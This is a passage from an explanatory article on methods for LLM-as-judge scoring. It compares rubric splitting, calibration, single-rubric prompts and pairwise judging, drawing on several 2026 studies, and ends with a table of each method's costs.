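| Essays by English learners | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
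| Descriptions of data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Calibration gives both methods roughly the same average and spread as the human scores, so RULERS's remaining advantage, which is large for both sets of essays, probably comes from ordering the texts better. But the comparison slightly favors RULERS, because its calibration rule could learn from human scores how much weight to give each quality, while the rule for direct scores had only one number as input.

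Splitting the rubric doesn't explain the gain by itself. Hong and colleagues also tested CheckEval, an earlier checklist method, with the same calibration, and its agreement was about the same as for calibrated direct scores (0.55, 0.39, 0.33 and 0.58 on the four sets). Removing the evidence requirement from RULERS lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05, within the margin of error on each set. RULERS also did worse than CheckEval on the summaries with Llama models as judges.

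Requiring evidence could make a judge more conservative, because it may treat a missing quote as a missing feature. The RULERS prompt partly guards against this by having the judge report lower confidence when the evidence is weak. An evaluator of simulation reports could similarly record "no log attached" separately from the score for the work.

### When a single rubric works better

More elaborate scoring can also make a judge worse. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared a single prompt containing the whole rubric with several more complicated methods, including splitting the rubric into separate criteria, having an LLM rewrite it, and using a program to search for a better prompt. Experts had scored all the outputs.

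The table shows the average error for GPT-4.1, as a percentage of the scale.

| Outputs | Single rubric | Split rubric | Rewritten rubric | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| Answers about biology | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| Agents' attempts to order DNA | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |

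The single rubric was best on three of the four tests and nearly best on the essays. Splitting the rubric sometimes helped weaker models. On the biology answers, checking one item at a time reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% and GPT-4o mini's from 17.5% to 14.8%. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble applying many criteria at once.

The report's headline result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That reduction is relative to weaker judge models using the same rubric, not to the elaborate methods, so it shows the value of a better judge model. For example, on the replies to harmful requests, the older judge model Prometheus had an error of 34.6%, about 25 points more than GPT-4.1. The evidence for simpler prompts is in the comparison above.

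RAND's results conflict less with those for RULERS than they seem to, because in both studies splitting the rubric gave no consistent benefit by itself. RULERS added calibration on 200 human-scored texts, while RAND tuned the weights of its criteria on 85 artificial examples.

Average error can also hide a judge's complete failure to tell better outputs from worse ones. With the optimized prompt, four different models had the same error on the DNA-ordering task, 18.8%, and identical results in the statistical test against the baseline. The models probably gave the same scores as one another, perhaps one score for every attempt. Giving every attempt the same score can still produce a modest average error if most attempts are of similar quality.

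### Showing the judge two outputs at once

Pairwise judging can separate outputs that would tie if the judge scored each one separately. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, give an example from emergency medicine. On a severity scale from 1 to 4, GPT-4.1 gave a 4 both to a child with no pulse or breathing and to an injured child who had a pulse and made eye contact. Clinicians had given the first child a 4 and the second a 2. The difference is obvious when the two descriptions are side by side.

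A pairwise judge picks the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one, so a tendency to avoid parts of the scale matters much less. It can pick a slightly better output even if it would have given both a 7. If the prompt doesn't allow ties, the judge has to pick one, but its choice will be close to random when it detects no difference.

The disadvantage of pairwise judging is that it counts a narrow win as much as a large one. Suppose a new system's output is 0.2 points better in 90 cases and 5 points worse in the other 10, perhaps because its simulation failed. The new system wins 90% of comparisons, but its average quality is 0.32 points lower. Dev and colleagues similarly consider pairwise judging of limited use when an evaluator needs a more detailed scale.

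Chopra and colleagues' system, Attune, turns comparisons back into scores. An LLM judge compares about a quarter of all possible pairs of records and either chooses one or declares a tie. A program then looks for the scores that contradict these verdicts least, counting a contradicted tie twice as heavily as a contradicted win. This weighting discourages score differences between records that the judge considers equal.

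The program can also handle circular verdicts. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can satisfy all three verdicts, so the program's scores contradict at least one. Every win requires a difference of at least one point, however small the judge thought the difference was, so the scores show a consistent order but don't reliably measure how far apart the records are.

On 86 emergency patients, Attune matched the clinicians' score 60% of the time, compared with 36% for an ordinary scoring prompt. The gains were much smaller on essays (18% versus 12%) and on the relevance of products to a search (56% versus 54%). Clearer scoring rules helped the ordinary prompt more than comparisons did, as adding the emergency dataset's own guidelines raised its match rate to 78%. Attune reached 86% with the same guidelines.

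The number of comparisons grows quickly if the judge compares every pair of records. With 500 records, comparing just a quarter of the pairs takes about 31,000 comparisons, while scoring each record separately takes 500 calls. A developer comparing two systems needs far fewer comparisons because each case has only one relevant pair. For 100 cases, judging each pair in both orders to balance position bias takes 200 calls, the same number as scoring each output once, though each comparison prompt contains two outputs. With many systems, scoring outputs separately takes far fewer calls.

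### What each method costs and which problem it addresses

The best way to ask the judge depends on why its scores are too close together. A judge that detects a difference but loses it by rounding the scores needs a different remedy from one that doesn't detect it.

| Method | Problem it addresses | Main cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected scores | Rounding and random variation in ratings | Requires access to the model's probabilities; fails with some models |
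| A familiar scale with a clear rule for the maximum | Favorite numbers and an unused top of the scale | Almost free, but may increase ties at the maximum |
| Contrastive decoding | Favorite numbers shared by a model family | Requires a second model, access to probabilities and some human scores for tuning |
| RULERS | Vague standards and mismatched scales | Uses two to four times as much text as direct scoring, plus about 200 human scores |
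| Pairwise judging | Reluctance to use the whole scale | Doesn't measure the size of a difference; expensive with many systems |
| A stronger judge model | Failure to notice differences | Usually costs more per call |

After changing the method, the developer has to score the old system's outputs again. If those outputs and their logs are still available, the developer only needs to call the judge again and doesn't have to rerun the old system.
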